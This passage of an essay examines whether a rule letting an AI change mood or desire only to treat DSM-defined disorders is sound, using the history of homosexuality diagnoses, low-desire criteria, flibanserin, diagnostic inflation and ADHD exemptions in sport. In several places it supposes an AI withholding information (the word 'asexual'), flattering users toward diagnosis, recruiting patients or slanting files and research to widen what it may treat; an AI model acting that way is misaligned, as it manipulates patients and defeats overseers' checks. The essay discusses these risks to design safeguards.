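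In Wakefield's reconstruction, Spitzer reasons that in an overpopulated world with widespread birth control, most people no longer think that love and sex are chiefly for having children. They value mutual affection and satisfaction, which gay couples can have. Being gay therefore need not harm anyone, apart from the effects of oppression. Spitzer could use the same reasoning to keep the other sexual deviations in the manual, on the grounds that they interfere with fully mutual relationships, although Wakefield admits that this is more plausible for some deviations than for others.

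Boorse had already accused Spitzer of applying the test unevenly. Spitzer counted disapproval and trouble with the law as harm when other unusual sexual interests caused them, but ignored them when they happened to gay people. Wakefield accepts that there were inconsistencies but thinks the central argument survives them.

Boorse argued in 2024 that psychiatry cannot use the harm condition to avoid asking about dysfunction. On his own account a disease need not be harmful, so Spitzer's judgment about the value of heterosexuality was irrelevant. He also denies that homosexuality is harmless in the way Wakefield's argument requires, and says it harms some people far more than the little red dot on Wakefield's abdomen harms him. He leaves the details for another paper, but an obvious example would be a gay man who badly wants biological children with the man he loves, a loss that would remain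 in a society without prejudice.

Wakefield could reply that most people no longer think such a loss makes someone's love life a failure. But this makes the protection of gay people depend on opinions about reproduction, which can change. Governments in many rich countries now worry about too few births rather than too many. If one of them convinced its citizens that having children was the main point of love, Spitzer's argument would stop working there, even though nobody had learned anything new about gay people. Wakefield's later requirement that the values have survived criticism makes this less likely, but people may disagree about which values meet it.

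Boorse has to leave open the possibility that exclusive attraction to one's own sex is a disease, because it makes reproduction less likely. That may be acceptable in a pathology textbook, since he doesn't mean the word "disease" to decide whom doctors treat. But it is a problem for a treatment-only rule, which lets the AI act on whatever counts as a disease. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Natural Variations of Human Sexuality* rejects the disease label altogether and describes being lesbian, gay or bisexual as natural variation.

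### What an AI could have done in 1970

The table shows whether each account, applied on its own, would have allowed an AI to alter a gay man's orientation without asking for his consent.

| What the AI follows | 1970 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| The current DSM | Yes | No |
| Spitzer's distress test | Only if he was distressed about it | Only if he is distressed about it |
| Boorse | Only if it is subnormal function, which is disputed | The same |
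| Wakefield, using his society's attitudes | Yes, if it involves a dysfunction | No, where people accept gay relationships |
| Wakefield, using values that survive criticism | Probably not | Probably not |
| Value-laden accounts based on shared norms | Yes | Depends on the country |

Requiring consent would have helped, but only partly. Spitzer's paper mentions gay people who saw a psychiatrist only because a court referred them or their family insisted. Others came voluntarily after a lifetime of hearing that they were sick.

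In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath of Tulane University published *Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male*. They had used electrodes to stimulate part of a young gay man's reward system in an attempt to make him want women. This was wireheading used to change someone's desires, and because DSM-II classed his desires as a disorder, a treatment-only rule would have let an AI do it.

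Many gay people escaped lasting change in those years because the treatments didn't work. Spitzer claimed in 1973 that modern methods let a significant proportion of those who wanted to change do so, but Drescher says nobody ever properly verified the psychoanalysts' reports of cures. The American Psychiatric Association later warned, in a statement quoted by Psychiatric News, that such therapy could lead to depression, anxiety and self-destructive behaviour, because a therapist who sides with society's prejudices may strengthen a patient's self-hatred. A capable AI might succeed where those therapists failed, and then, as in Améry's case, its patients' later satisfaction would be no evidence that the diagnosis had been right.

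### Low desire from DSM-III to DSM-5

The manual first gave low sexual desire its own diagnosis in 1980, the year it also introduced the diagnosis of ego-dystonic homosexuality. Later editions changed the name and, more importantly, whose unhappiness counted toward the diagnosis.

| Edition | Diagnosis | Distress the criteria required |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-III (1980) | Inhibited sexual desire | None |
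| DSM-III-R (1987) | Hypoactive sexual desire disorder | None |
| DSM-IV (1994) | Hypoactive sexual desire disorder | The patient's distress, or difficulty between partners |
| DSM-5 (2013) | Female sexual interest/arousal disorder; male hypoactive sexual desire disorder | The patient's own distress |

DSM-III noted that clinicians would rarely make the diagnosis unless the lack of desire troubled the patient or the patient's partner. DSM-IV made this a requirement, as it did for many other diagnoses, to separate disorder from normal variation.

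A woman who has never much wanted sex may not mind, but her husband may mind a great deal. Under DSM-IV, their quarrels could have been enough for a diagnosis, and an AI limited to treating disorders could then have raised her desire to suit him. DSM-5 requires that she herself be distressed, and it says that wanting sex less than one's partner does is not sufficient for a diagnosis. But years of quarrels may well distress her, and she could then meet the distress requirement.

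For women, DSM-5 requires at least three of six symptoms for at least six months, including little interest in sex, few sexual thoughts, and little pleasure or bodily sensation during sex. Varga and colleagues point out that a clinician should not make the diagnosis if serious relationship difficulties explain the symptoms, and should look for the cause in the relationship if a woman's partner abuses her. This is one of the few places where the manual takes a symptom's cause into account, as Horwitz and Wakefield want it to do for sadness. If an AI could change desire only to treat a disorder, this exclusion would stop it from restoring a woman's desire for a partner who abuses her.

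### The exception for asexual people

Asexual people feel little or no sexual attraction to anyone, and they make up roughly 0.4–1% of the population, according to surveys. While the American Psychiatric Association was drafting DSM-5, a group from the Asexual Visibility and Education Network asked it to exempt asexual people from diagnoses of low desire. Under the published manual, clinicians should not diagnose a woman if her identifying as asexual better explains her lifelong lack of desire, and a similar exception applies to men. *Hypoactive sexual desire disorder and asexuality* (2020) disputes the widely shared social media claim that DSM-5 classifies asexuality as a disorder.

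The exception depends on whether people call themselves asexual. Some start to only when they read about asexuality, after years of feeling different from everyone around them. A woman who is distressed because she thinks she must be broken could qualify for treatment in January but might not in March, after coming across the word "asexual", even though her desire hasn't changed. An AI that was trying to treat her would therefore have a reason not to mention the word.

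### Comparing asexual people with women who have the diagnosis

The exception would not have to depend on a label if researchers could measure a difference between asexuality and a desire disorder. In *Cognitive processing of sexual cues in asexual individuals and heterosexual women*, Brown, Peragine and colleagues (2021) looked for such a difference by comparing 42 asexual people with 25 heterosexual women who met the DSM-5 criteria for a desire disorder. Sixteen of these women had lost the desire they once had, and nine had never had much.

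An eye-tracker recorded where each participant looked while viewing 20 pairs of pictures for ten seconds a pair. One picture in each pair showed a man and woman having sex, and the other showed a clothed couple doing something ordinary. Both groups of diagnosed women looked longer at the sexual pictures, while the asexual participants showed no preference. The differences were large, at 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations.

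The participants also rated sex on scales between opposite words, such as good and bad. The women with lifelong low desire and the asexual participants gave similar ratings, which were much less favourable than those of the women who had lost their desire. A test of unconscious associations with sexual words found no clear difference between the three groups.

Bradshaw, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Asexuality vs. sexual interest/arousal disorder*, analysed the first glance at each pair and found that the diagnosed women were drawn more to the sexual picture on two of three measures. The recordings came from the same experiment, so this result provides only limited confirmation.

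An earlier study, which Brown and colleagues summarise, found that asexual people had lower desire than women with the diagnosis, but also less distress about sex and fewer symptoms of depression. The diagnosis requires distress, so the difference in distress was bound to appear and can't show that asexuality and the diagnosed disorder are different in kind. The gap in desire and sexual behaviour was smaller between asexual people and women with lifelong low desire.

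Brotto and Yule (2016) reviewed the wider research and concluded that there was not enough evidence to class asexuality as a psychiatric condition or a disorder of desire. That seems right for asexual people as a group. The experiments also give some reason to separate them from women who have lost their desire but feel attraction and know what they are missing. There is little evidence on women with lifelong low desire. Brown and colleagues planned for 22 participants in each group but had only nine of these women when the pandemic stopped the study. An AI does not yet have a test it could use to decide whether one of these women has a disorder or an orientation, because no such test exists.

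The philosophers' accounts don't supply one either. Boorse would probably have to count a contented asexual woman as diseased, because sexual desire presumably has a function in reproduction and asexual people, at 1% of the population, fall below a cut-off of 2.3%. Wakefield could say that she has no disorder because nothing is harming her, but if she became unhappy about her lack of desire, he would have to decide whether a mechanism had failed.

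### Flibanserin

The best-known drug for low desire is flibanserin (Addyi), a daily hormone-free pill that acts on the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it in 2010 and 2013, then approved it in 2015 for women who had lost their desire before menopause. Fortune's *Female libido pill gets expanded approval for menopause by FDA* (2025) reports that the agency extended the approval on 15 December 2025 to women past menopause and under 65. NEJM Clinician dates the change to January 2026 and says it was based on two randomised trials from 2014 and 2017.

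Flibanserin's effect is small. *Efficacy and Safety of Flibanserin for the Treatment of Hypoactive Sexual Desire Disorder in Women* (Loes Jaspers and colleagues, 2016) combined eight trials with 5,914 women and found that the drug added about half a satisfying sexual event a month compared with a placebo. In the 2014 trial, with about 950 women past menopause, those on flibanserin gained one such event a month, compared with 0.6 for those on placebo. Dizziness and nausea are common side effects, according to Drug Topics' *FDA Expands Approval of Flibanserin for Postmenopausal Women’s Sexual Health* (2025).

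Because this drug is so weak, the main harms to a woman from a mistaken diagnosis are some wasted money and some dizziness. The diagnosis would matter much more if an AI had a method that reliably changed how much people wanted sex.

The 2025 extension also shows that whether a drug counts as treatment or enhancement can depend on the reference class. Desire often declines with age, so a woman of 60 may want sex much less than she did at 40 and still be typical for her age. Boorse would compare her with other women of about 60 and might well find no disease, in which case the drug would be enhancement. The same drug would be treatment if the baseline were her own desire at 40. The FDA did not have to choose between these baselines, because it approved the drug for a diagnosis that depends on whether she is distressed.

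### Distress as a test for disordered desire

Requiring distress for a diagnosis protects people who are content. In 1970, it would have kept an AI from changing the desires of any gay man who was satisfied with his life. But it also means that the same desire can be a disorder in someone who is ashamed of it and normal in someone who isn't.

Suppose 30 of every 100 women have low desire and six of them are distressed about it, which is close to the share who reported severe distress in a recent German survey. Only those six qualify for the diagnosis. Now suppose magazines, drug advertisements and disappointed partners persuade half of the other 24 that something is wrong with them. Eighteen women now qualify, three times as many, although nobody's desire has changed. An AI that gained from treating people could produce the same result by telling women truthfully that they want sex less often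 than average.

Critics of the diagnosis have long made a similar complaint. Varga and colleagues report that defenders point to patients' reported suffering, while critics reply that it may come from failing to meet social expectations or a partner's wishes. Both claims can be true of the same woman, since distress that comes from these pressures is still distress.

In an experiment, Varga and colleagues gave 392 Americans short descriptions of a person with unusually low or high desire. They varied whether the person minded and whether the person's society minded. Participants agreed more strongly that the condition was a disorder when the person minded (an average rating of 4.38, versus 3.16 when the person did not). They also saw more dysfunction in someone who minded. Society's attitude did not significantly affect ratings of disorder or of whether doctors should intervene.

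So people seem to think that what matters is how someone feels about their own desire. In a written description, a researcher can vary that feeling separately from other people's attitudes, but outside an experiment people learn to be bothered by their desires largely from each other. Almost no man in a 1950s suburb could have formed an opinion of his own attraction to men without first hearing what everyone else thought of such attraction.

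One fix is to also require a dysfunction, as Wakefield does, so that shame alone cannot make someone a patient. This works well when a woman's desire vanishes after an illness or a new medicine, because the change suggests that something has gone wrong, but it works badly for lifelong low desire, where nobody knows how to tell a failed mechanism from an unusual one.

Another repair is to ask whether the distress would remain if nobody else minded. A woman who used to enjoy sex and misses it would probably still miss it. Most of the gay men who sought a cure in 1970 would surely have wanted one less in a society that accepted them. But shame can last long after the disapproval that caused it, and some people would reject the question. A devout man who believes that his desires are sinful may regard this belief as his own considered judgment, and he would object to an AI telling him that he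 had merely absorbed it from others.

An AI could at least address the distress before trying to change the desire. It could tell a woman that desire varies widely and that some people are asexual, help her talk to her partner, and then see whether she still wanted more desire. The rule allows all of this without a diagnosis. This approach would delay treatment, perhaps by a few weeks, for women who are already sure they want it. That seems a minor drawback, because a woman can still ask for the drug once her shame has lifted, but if an AI has already changed her desires, she can't easily tell whether she would have wanted the change.

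### Excessive desire

Doctors have also diagnosed people for wanting sex too much. They once called the condition nymphomania in women and satyriasis in men. Women suffered more from the diagnosis, because people often admired the same appetite in men. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 included "excessive sexual drive". The American Psychiatric Association considered adding "hypersexual disorder" to DSM-5 but decided against it.

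ICD-11 replaced excessive sexual drive with "compulsive sexual behaviour disorder", which it groups with the impulse control disorders. The diagnosis depends on whether a person repeatedly fails to control sexual behaviour and continues it despite the damage, so strong desire alone is not enough. This is a much safer criterion for an AI than a level of desire, because it does not permit the AI to reduce the desire of someone who enjoys sex four times a day and whose work doesn't suffer.

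Under ICD-11, distress is also not sufficient if it comes entirely from moral disapproval of one's own sexual urges or behaviour. A man who watches pornography twice a week and hates himself for it because his church condemns it doesn't have the disorder on those grounds. The word "entirely" leaves room for argument, since he may also be losing sleep. Still, the clause addresses shame, and the DSM-5 criteria for low desire contain nothing like it, so a woman can meet them even when her distress comes entirely from the belief that a normal wife would want more.

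## How far diagnosis has expanded, and what that does to the rule

Low sexual desire had no diagnosis of its own until 1980, and prolonged grief had none in the DSM until 2022. If committees keep adding conditions like these, a treatment-only rule that relies on the manual will let an AI treat more people with each edition. Critics of psychiatry often complain that diagnosis is expanding, which can mean three different things. The manual can add a diagnosis, as DSM-5 did with binge eating disorder, or loosen the criteria for an existing one. Doctors can also apply unchanged criteria to more people.

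### Whether the criteria have become looser

Boysen, in *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness*, reviewed the changes to the criteria for 81 disorders and judged whether each change would, in theory, let more or fewer people meet the criteria. On this measure, 63% of the disorders became more inclusive, and every new edition moved in that direction.

In *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, Fabiano and Haslam (2020) compared rates of diagnosis instead. They collected 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same people on a single occasion using two consecutive editions, and divided the later edition's rate by the earlier one's. If 10% of a sample had a disorder under DSM-IV and 15% under DSM-5, the ratio would be 1.5. The average of the 476 ratios was 1.0.

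In The Conversation, Haslam gives the average ratio of diagnosis rates under each new edition to those under the previous one: 1.11 for DSM-III-R, 0.95 for DSM-IV and 1.01 for DSM-5. None of these differed reliably from 1. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that a typical disorder would be diagnosed about 6% more often under DSM-5 than under DSM-III. But the criteria for ADHD and autism became looser in 1987. In 2013, the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder and several eating disorders became looser, while those for autism became stricter.

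Both results can be right, because Boysen counted how many disorders became more or less inclusive but didn't measure by how much. Suppose that 63 of 100 disorders each gain 3% more patients, and the other 37 each lose 5%. Most disorders have become more inclusive, yet the average ratio is still 1.00. A change can also broaden the criteria but add hardly any patients, for instance if a committee adds an alternative symptom that nearly always accompanies the old ones.

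Fabiano and Haslam's figures are better evidence about what doctors would do with a new edition, but an average across disorders can hide large changes in how many people are diagnosed. If one revision raises the rate of a common disorder from 8% to 10%, and another cuts the rate of a rare one from 0.5% to 0.4%, the two ratios cancel out, but almost two more people in every hundred have a diagnosis. Samples of hospital patients can also hide a change, since looser criteria mainly affect people near the threshold for diagnosis, few of whom are in hospital.

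The method also can't detect the other two kinds of expansion. A new diagnosis has no earlier rate to compare with. Because the researchers applied both editions to the same people at the same time, the ratio would stay at 1.0 even if doctors had become twice as ready to make the diagnosis.

Boysen's measure may matter more for an AI. Doctors never diagnose everyone who could in theory meet the criteria, because most of those people don't come to a clinic. An AI that gained from treating people would have a reason to look for those who don't come, and it could talk to all of them.

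### Outward and downward expansion

*Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder* (Haslam, 2016) describes two forms of concept creep, Haslam's term for the spread of a concept. A concept expands horizontally when it starts to cover a new kind of problem, and vertically when it starts to cover milder cases of an old one.

A longer list of diagnoses doesn't prove that the concept of disorder has spread. DSM-I had 106 diagnoses and the last revision of DSM-IV had more than 300, but some of the growth came from splitting existing diagnoses into narrower ones. DSM-II, for example, replaced a single diagnosis of "sexual deviation" with eight.

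However, diagnosis has clearly expanded horizontally in some cases. DSM-II added eating problems, more kinds of sleep problem and a group of childhood behaviour disorders. DSM-III added social phobia, so a very shy adult who would have had no diagnosis in 1952 could have had one by 1980. DSM-5 added gambling addiction.

One of Haslam's examples of vertical expansion is the concept of trauma. A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder requires a traumatic event, which DSM-III defined as one "outside the range of usual human experience" that would distress almost anyone. DSM-III-R also counted threats to relatives and friends, and seeing someone else die or suffer a serious injury. DSM-IV widened the definition again and put more weight on how the person experienced the event. As the definition widens, more people count as having suffered a trauma, so more can be diagnosed with the disorder.

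In 2016 Haslam thought the inflation of disorder was "beyond dispute". After his study with Fabiano, he wrote that there was little evidence of vertical inflation, or expansion to milder cases, although new diagnoses had appeared. But the study doesn't rule out some of his earlier examples. Bipolar II disorder and cyclothymia are milder relatives of bipolar disorder, and each entered the manual as a separate diagnosis, so the study had no earlier rate to compare. A committee can therefore lower the threshold for illness without changing the old criteria. This matters for an AI that acts on mood, because people with cyclothymia have highs and lows that never reach full mania or major depression.

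Haslam also uses the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a looping effect. People who learn a new label see themselves and behave differently, and this changes what the label describes. Haslam suggests that wider diagnosis could make disorder seem ordinary, so people would feel less stigma and seek help sooner, and that this tolerance could widen the concept further. Wider diagnosis could also make people see themselves as patients with little control over their lives. He says there is surprisingly little research on either effect.

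### ADHD in adults

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a good example of doctors applying the same criteria to more people. To be diagnosed, an adult needs at least five of nine symptoms of inattention, such as losing things, or five of nine symptoms of hyperactivity and impulsiveness. The symptoms must have lasted six months and caused trouble in more than one setting, and several must have appeared before the age of 12. The criteria have not changed since 2013, when DSM-5 loosened them by lowering the number of symptoms an adult needs from six to five and raising the age cutoff for onset from seven to 12.

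In *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults*, Staley, Robinson and colleagues estimate from a late-2023 survey of 7,046 Americans that 6.0% of adults, or 15.5 million people, have a current ADHD diagnosis. More than half of them were diagnosed as adults. Staley and colleagues also note that doctors have prescribed more stimulants since the COVID-19 pandemic began, which a change in the diagnostic criteria can't explain.

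This does not prove that doctors are diagnosing too freely. Many of these adults may have had ADHD since childhood without anyone noticing, and more than a third had received no treatment in the previous year. But Staley and colleagues put the share of adults worldwide who have symptoms at 2–5%, lower than the American rate of diagnosis. The survey can't establish whether doctors are overdiagnosing, because people reported their own diagnoses and its online panels had response rates of about 4%.

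### The anti-doping rule

Sport has had a treatment-only rule for more than 20 years. Stimulants such as Adderall help people with ADHD concentrate, but they can also make a healthy athlete more alert. Anti-doping bodies therefore ban them in competition and let athletes with a diagnosis apply for a therapeutic use exemption.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets four conditions in its *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions*, and the athlete must show that each probably holds. The athlete must have a diagnosed condition, with clinical evidence for it. The drug must be a recognised treatment, with no reasonable alternative that the rules permit. The drug must not improve performance beyond what a return to the athlete's "normal state of health" would bring. The need for the drug must not result from earlier doping.

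WADA requires a diagnosis before an athlete may use an otherwise banned treatment, and the treatment is meant to return the athlete to normal health. WADA defines normal health separately for each athlete, as the health that person would have without the condition. This works well for asthma, because a doctor can measure how an athlete breathes between attacks, but badly for ADHD, which begins in childhood. Nobody has seen the athlete without ADHD, so a committee has to guess how well he would otherwise concentrate. An AI would have to make a similar guess about the healthy mood of someone who has been depressed since childhood.

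WADA's condition about earlier doping would be worth copying. An AI that had left someone dependent on stimulation could then not use the person's craving as grounds for more, although it would need permission to wean them off safely. WADA also grants exemptions after the fact when treatment was urgent, and an AI with a suicidal patient would need a similar exemption.

### Stimulants in baseball

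Major League Baseball (MLB) has its own drug programme. Its rules, which the players' union MLBPA publishes, require a documented medical need for the drug at the prescribed dose. The section on exemptions has no equivalent of WADA's limit on improvement, so an exemption depends mostly on the diagnosis.

Baseball banned amphetamines in 2006. The league refused to tell George Mitchell, the former senator investigating doping in the sport, how many players had exemptions, but a congressman later obtained the figures and read them on live television. The Los Angeles Times' *When drugs put game in focus* reports that 28 players had exemptions for attention-deficit drugs in 2006 and 103 did in 2007. The number reached 119 in 2013, according to MLB's *Independent program administrator issues annual report*. Newsday's *MLB, union say there was 1 positive test* reports that 2023 was the tenth straight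 year of decline, and MLB's *Independent Program Administrator Issues Annual Report* (2025) lists 54 exemptions.

Baseball Prospectus calculated that 9% of the 1,252 men who played in 2015 had an exemption, nearly always for ADHD, when the National Institute of Mental Health estimated that 5.4% of American men had the disorder. This comparison understates the gap, because a player needs an exemption only if he takes a banned stimulant, and only a third of the adults with a diagnosis in Staley and colleagues' survey had taken stimulants in the past year.

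| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Players with an exemption, 2015 | 9% |
| Players with an ADHD exemption, 2025 | About 4.5% |
| American adults with a current ADHD diagnosis, 2023 | 6.0% |
| American adults taking stimulants for ADHD, 2023 | 2.0% |

The 2025 figure assumes 1,200 players (30 clubs with 40 men each). By then players were more than twice as likely as other adults to be taking stimulants for ADHD, but age could account for some of this. Staley and colleagues' figures imply that about 9% of Americans aged 25 to 49 have a diagnosis. If a third of them take stimulants, that is about 3% of the age group.

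The earlier, larger gap has several possible explanations. The Los Angeles Times' *Over 100 major leaguers approved for ADD drugs* (2010) reports a perception that players were using the diagnosis to get around the amphetamine ban. Baseball's management told Associated Press (2010) that ADHD is more common among young men than in the general population. Restless children may also be more likely to take up sport. CHADD's *What's Up with Athletes and ADHD?* describes a review by Doug Hyun Han and colleagues, who found that 7% of college athletes took stimulants for ADHD. Players can also afford good doctors, who may catch cases that others miss.

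Age and temperament could explain a rate that was always high, but not why exemptions nearly quadrupled in a year. The amphetamine ban explains the jump much better, though not every new exemption was necessarily a way to cheat. Some players may have been taking amphetamines for a real but undiagnosed problem, and gone to a doctor once the league started testing.

Exemptions then fell by 55% between 2013 and 2025. The DSM's criteria did not change in that time, and doctors were prescribing more stimulants to everyone else, so stricter checking seems the most likely cause. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the league had toughened its requirements after the congressional hearings and the number had barely changed by 2010. Strict checks presumably also turn away some players who need the drug. Few players seem to have started taking it secretly as a result, since seven positive tests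 for Adderall led to discipline in 2013 and none for any stimulant did in 2025.

If stricter checking was the cause, a rule for AI has to specify which edition of the criteria to use and who applies them.

### The plan for a continuously updated DSM

In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association published papers proposing a new four-part assessment. Clinicians would record the circumstances of a patient's life, biological markers, diagnoses, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur in many disorders. In *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab explains that the planning committee wants to make regular improvements to an online manual instead of occasional large revisions.

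Under this plan, the limit on what an AI may do could change at any time, and few people would notice. When DSM-5 came out, Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV, campaigned publicly against its new diagnoses. A small online update probably wouldn't provoke a similar campaign.

Biological markers could give an AI something to measure that doesn't depend on its own goals, but the subcommittee on markers says that only those for Alzheimer's disease are accurate enough for routine diagnosis. For example, people in the top tenth for genetic risk of schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. If about 1% of other people have schizophrenia, roughly 98% of this high-risk group don't.

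Some biological markers are more useful for choosing a treatment than for deciding who is ill. About 27% of patients with depression have raised levels of a protein that indicates inflammation, and they respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the most common type. An AI with this information could choose treatments better, but it would be no less likely to treat people who were well.

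Quality of life is a bigger risk to the rule. Another subcommittee wants it to be an essential part of diagnosis, along with functioning. Functioning is what a person can do, such as hold down a job, while quality of life includes how satisfied the person feels. Recording both makes sense for doctors, because two patients who have stopped working may feel very differently about it. But an AI that took a satisfaction score as its target could always try to raise it further, which would bring the World Health Organization's standard of complete well-being back into the rule. The subcommittee does not seem to want doctors to diagnose people for low satisfaction alone, so the main danger is how engineers might use the score.

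Aftab criticises the manual for leaving "dysfunction" undefined. He thinks that in practice the word has its everyday meaning, that something is "not doing what it is supposed to do" by ordinary expectations. He suggests that the committee should either say this openly or remove dysfunction from the definition. If the committee removed it, the manual would cover forms of distress, impairment and harm to others that bring people to clinics, and Aftab would add "Related Mental Health Problems" to its title.

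Removing the dysfunction requirement would probably help patients, because doctors need a manual that covers everyone they can help. Aftab thinks the existing criteria are, if anything, too conservative, because clinicians see a great deal of serious distress that fits no diagnosis. But the manual would then no longer work as a limit on what an AI may do. People also go to clinics because of bad marriages, and the treatment-only rule works only if the manual leaves some unhappy people out.

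Another of Aftab's complaints suggests a way around this problem. Doctors choose the threshold for high blood pressure to manage the risk of heart disease, but the DSM's thresholds don't seem to be best for any particular purpose. He wants the manual to disclose where a different threshold would serve a different goal. Treatment by an AI could be one of those goals, with a stricter threshold than the one doctors use.

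In *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo raise the more basic objection that most DSM diagnoses have never been shown to be real illnesses. By their count, researchers in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses from evidence on symptoms, heredity, course of illness and biology, and DSM-III expanded these to 292. One of their proposals is to rank diagnoses by the strength of the evidence. The rule could then let an AI treat only those near the top, which would presumably include severe depression and mania. Such a rule would exclude weak new diagnoses, but also some real conditions that researchers have not studied much.

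### Three ways to tie an AI to a manual

Engineers who wanted to base the rule on the DSM could make the AI follow whichever edition is current, or keep it on one edition permanently. They could also let the AI apply its own concept of disorder and use the manual only for advice. The table shows which kinds of expansion would allow the AI to treat more people.

| Design | New diagnoses | Looser criteria | Wider use of the same criteria |
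|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the current manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix one edition | No | No | Yes |
| Use the AI's own concept | Up to the AI | Up to the AI | Up to the AI |

An AI that follows the current manual benefits from corrections to it, such as the removal of homosexuality. But the AI could influence what goes into the manual. The committee plans to invite proposals and judge them on the evidence, and an AI that ran trials and wrote papers might supply much of that evidence. Even if its work were honest, studying mostly the conditions it could treat would give those conditions the strongest case for inclusion.

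Using one fixed edition of the DSM prevents this and lets anyone read the rule. It also preserves that edition's mistakes, and some diagnoses in DSM-5-TR may look as bad in 50 years as DSM-II's diagnosis of homosexuality does now. The way people apply the text can still change, as the rise and fall of exemptions in baseball suggests.

An AI with its own concept of disorder might recognise a prejudice before psychiatrists did. But people could no longer check its decisions against a text, and they would have to trust its judgment on the question that the rule was meant to stop it from deciding. If Haslam is right about concept creep, retraining a language model on newer text could also widen its concept of disorder without any committee voting for the change.

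Combining the first two designs looks better than using any of the three alone. The AI would start from a fixed edition and immediately adopt any later change that removed a diagnosis or tightened its criteria, but it would adopt new diagnoses and looser criteria only after people had approved them specifically for use by an AI. The 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder would have taken effect immediately. Dropping the bereavement exception in 2013 would have needed separate approval because it loosened the criteria for depression.

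This would sometimes delay help. Post-traumatic stress disorder was new in DSM-III, so traumatised veterans would have had to wait for a second committee before an AI could treat them. That delay seems tolerable as long as they could see a human doctor in the meantime. Patients are still ill after a committee tightens the criteria for their illness, so the AI should also be allowed to finish treating its existing patients.

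### If the AI makes the diagnosis

None of these designs controls how widely the AI applies the criteria, and a small bias could have a large effect. Suppose a careful clinician assesses a group of restless but healthy adults for the nine symptoms of inattention, and judges each symptom to be present 30% of the time, independently of the others. About 10% of the group will have the five symptoms needed for a diagnosis. If an AI judges each symptom to be present 40% of the time, about 27% will. The exact figures would differ in practice because real symptoms tend to occur together. A reviewer who checked the AI's answers one at a time might find little wrong with any of them.

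Chatbots that flatter their users would probably lean toward diagnosis, since a user who says he thinks he has ADHD is inviting agreement. Scale makes this worse, because a single AI with millions of users could make the same error with all of them. Some doctors are too strict and others too lax, so their errors partly cancel out and a patient can get a second opinion.

Anti-doping bodies already deal with diagnoses from clinicians who may have a reason to give them. Baseball forbids team doctors to prescribe banned stimulants to players without special approval. Sport Integrity Australia's *ASDMAC ADHD TUE Checklist* rejects lists of symptoms and bare statements that an athlete meets the DSM criteria, and asks for a letter with the athlete's own clinical history. The US Anti-Doping Agency's *ADHD Checklist* tells doctors that the agency's committee of psychiatrists and psychologists must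 be able to make the same diagnosis from the file "without ever seeing the patient".

A rule for AI could similarly separate the system that diagnoses from the one that treats, and make sure that the first gains nothing from a positive diagnosis. But reviewing only the file would be a weaker check on an AI than on a doctor. An AI that wrote the file could choose and phrase the evidence so well that almost any reader would agree with its diagnosis, including another AI with the same training. Human clinicians would therefore need to interview a random sample of people themselves, including some whom the AI had found healthy. If the clinicians diagnosed 100 people in a sample of 1,000 and the AI had diagnosed 270 of the same 1,000, the bias would be obvious.

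Publishing the totals regularly would help too. Baseball now reports every year how many exemptions it has granted and for which conditions, whereas the 2007 jump became public only because Congress asked.

Such checks can also lapse. In December 2026 Major League Baseball and the players' union suspended drug testing for the second time in five years because the agreement behind their programme had expired, according to Associated Press' *MLB, union suspend drug testing following lapse of agreement* (2026). An AI that treats mood or desire should instead, by default, take no new patients while nobody is reviewing its diagnoses.

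## Whether disorder should decide what an AI may do

Even if clinicians and an AI always agreed about who has a disorder, the treatment-only rule would still let the AI help Anna, whose depression lowered her mood to 28, and require it to refuse Ben, whose mood has been at 31 all his life. Accurate diagnosis doesn't explain why a diagnosis should matter so much in deciding whom the AI may help.

### The argument in three premises

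The moral case for the rule runs as follows:

1. If a person's mood or desire is disordered, an AI has a special reason to change it.
2. If it is not disordered, the AI has no such reason.
3. Without such a reason, the AI should leave the person's mood and desires alone.
4. So an AI should change mood or desire only when it is disordered.

"Change" here means acting on mood or desire directly, not through its ordinary causes.

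The argument is valid, but whether its premises are true depends on what "such a reason" means. If it means a reason that comes from having a disorder, premise 2 is trivially true, but premise 3 becomes the claim that only disorder could justify changing someone's mood, which critics deny. If it means any reason of similar strength, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 is false if a healthy person could gain as much from a change as a patient does.

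### What disorder adds to unhappiness

The obvious reason to treat depression is that it makes people miserable. Many people without a disorder are miserable too, so a defense of premise 1 has to show what disorder adds to the case for treatment.

Norman Daniels, who discussed the two short boys, bases the duty to provide health care on fair opportunity. Illness shrinks the range of lives a person could pursue with their talents. A just society owes its members a fair chance at that range, so it owes them health care, much as it owes them schooling. A student who can't get out of bed for a year because of depression loses part of that range. Ben's gloom may have lost him jobs and friends as well, but Daniels would probably count it among his natural traits, like a poor singing voice.

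This is a good argument about what people can claim from each other. Rueda, García-Barranquero and Lara (2021), in *Doctor, please make me freer*, describe Daniels's use of normal functioning as a guide to what public resources must guarantee. But a health service can refuse to pay for Ben's treatment without anyone thinking it wrong for him to buy it himself. Daniels says only that knowing something is an enhancement should raise a "moral warning flag". His argument gives almost no support to premise 3. It supports premise 1 where resources are scarce, but an AI that could help Ben for a few pence would not take anything from Anna.

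The philosopher Erik Malmqvist argues that curing illness does more than enhancement to help people live well and run their own lives. That is probably true on average, but not always. Roberts (2014), in *Treating the Enhancement Debate*, gives the example of someone with low self-esteem but no depression, who might feel better on the antidepressant Prozac. He thinks giving her the drug is plainly permissible, and that inventing a disorder to justify it would medicalise an ordinary problem. It is doubtful that Prozac would help her, but if an AI found something that did, she might gain more from it than a patient with mild depression would.

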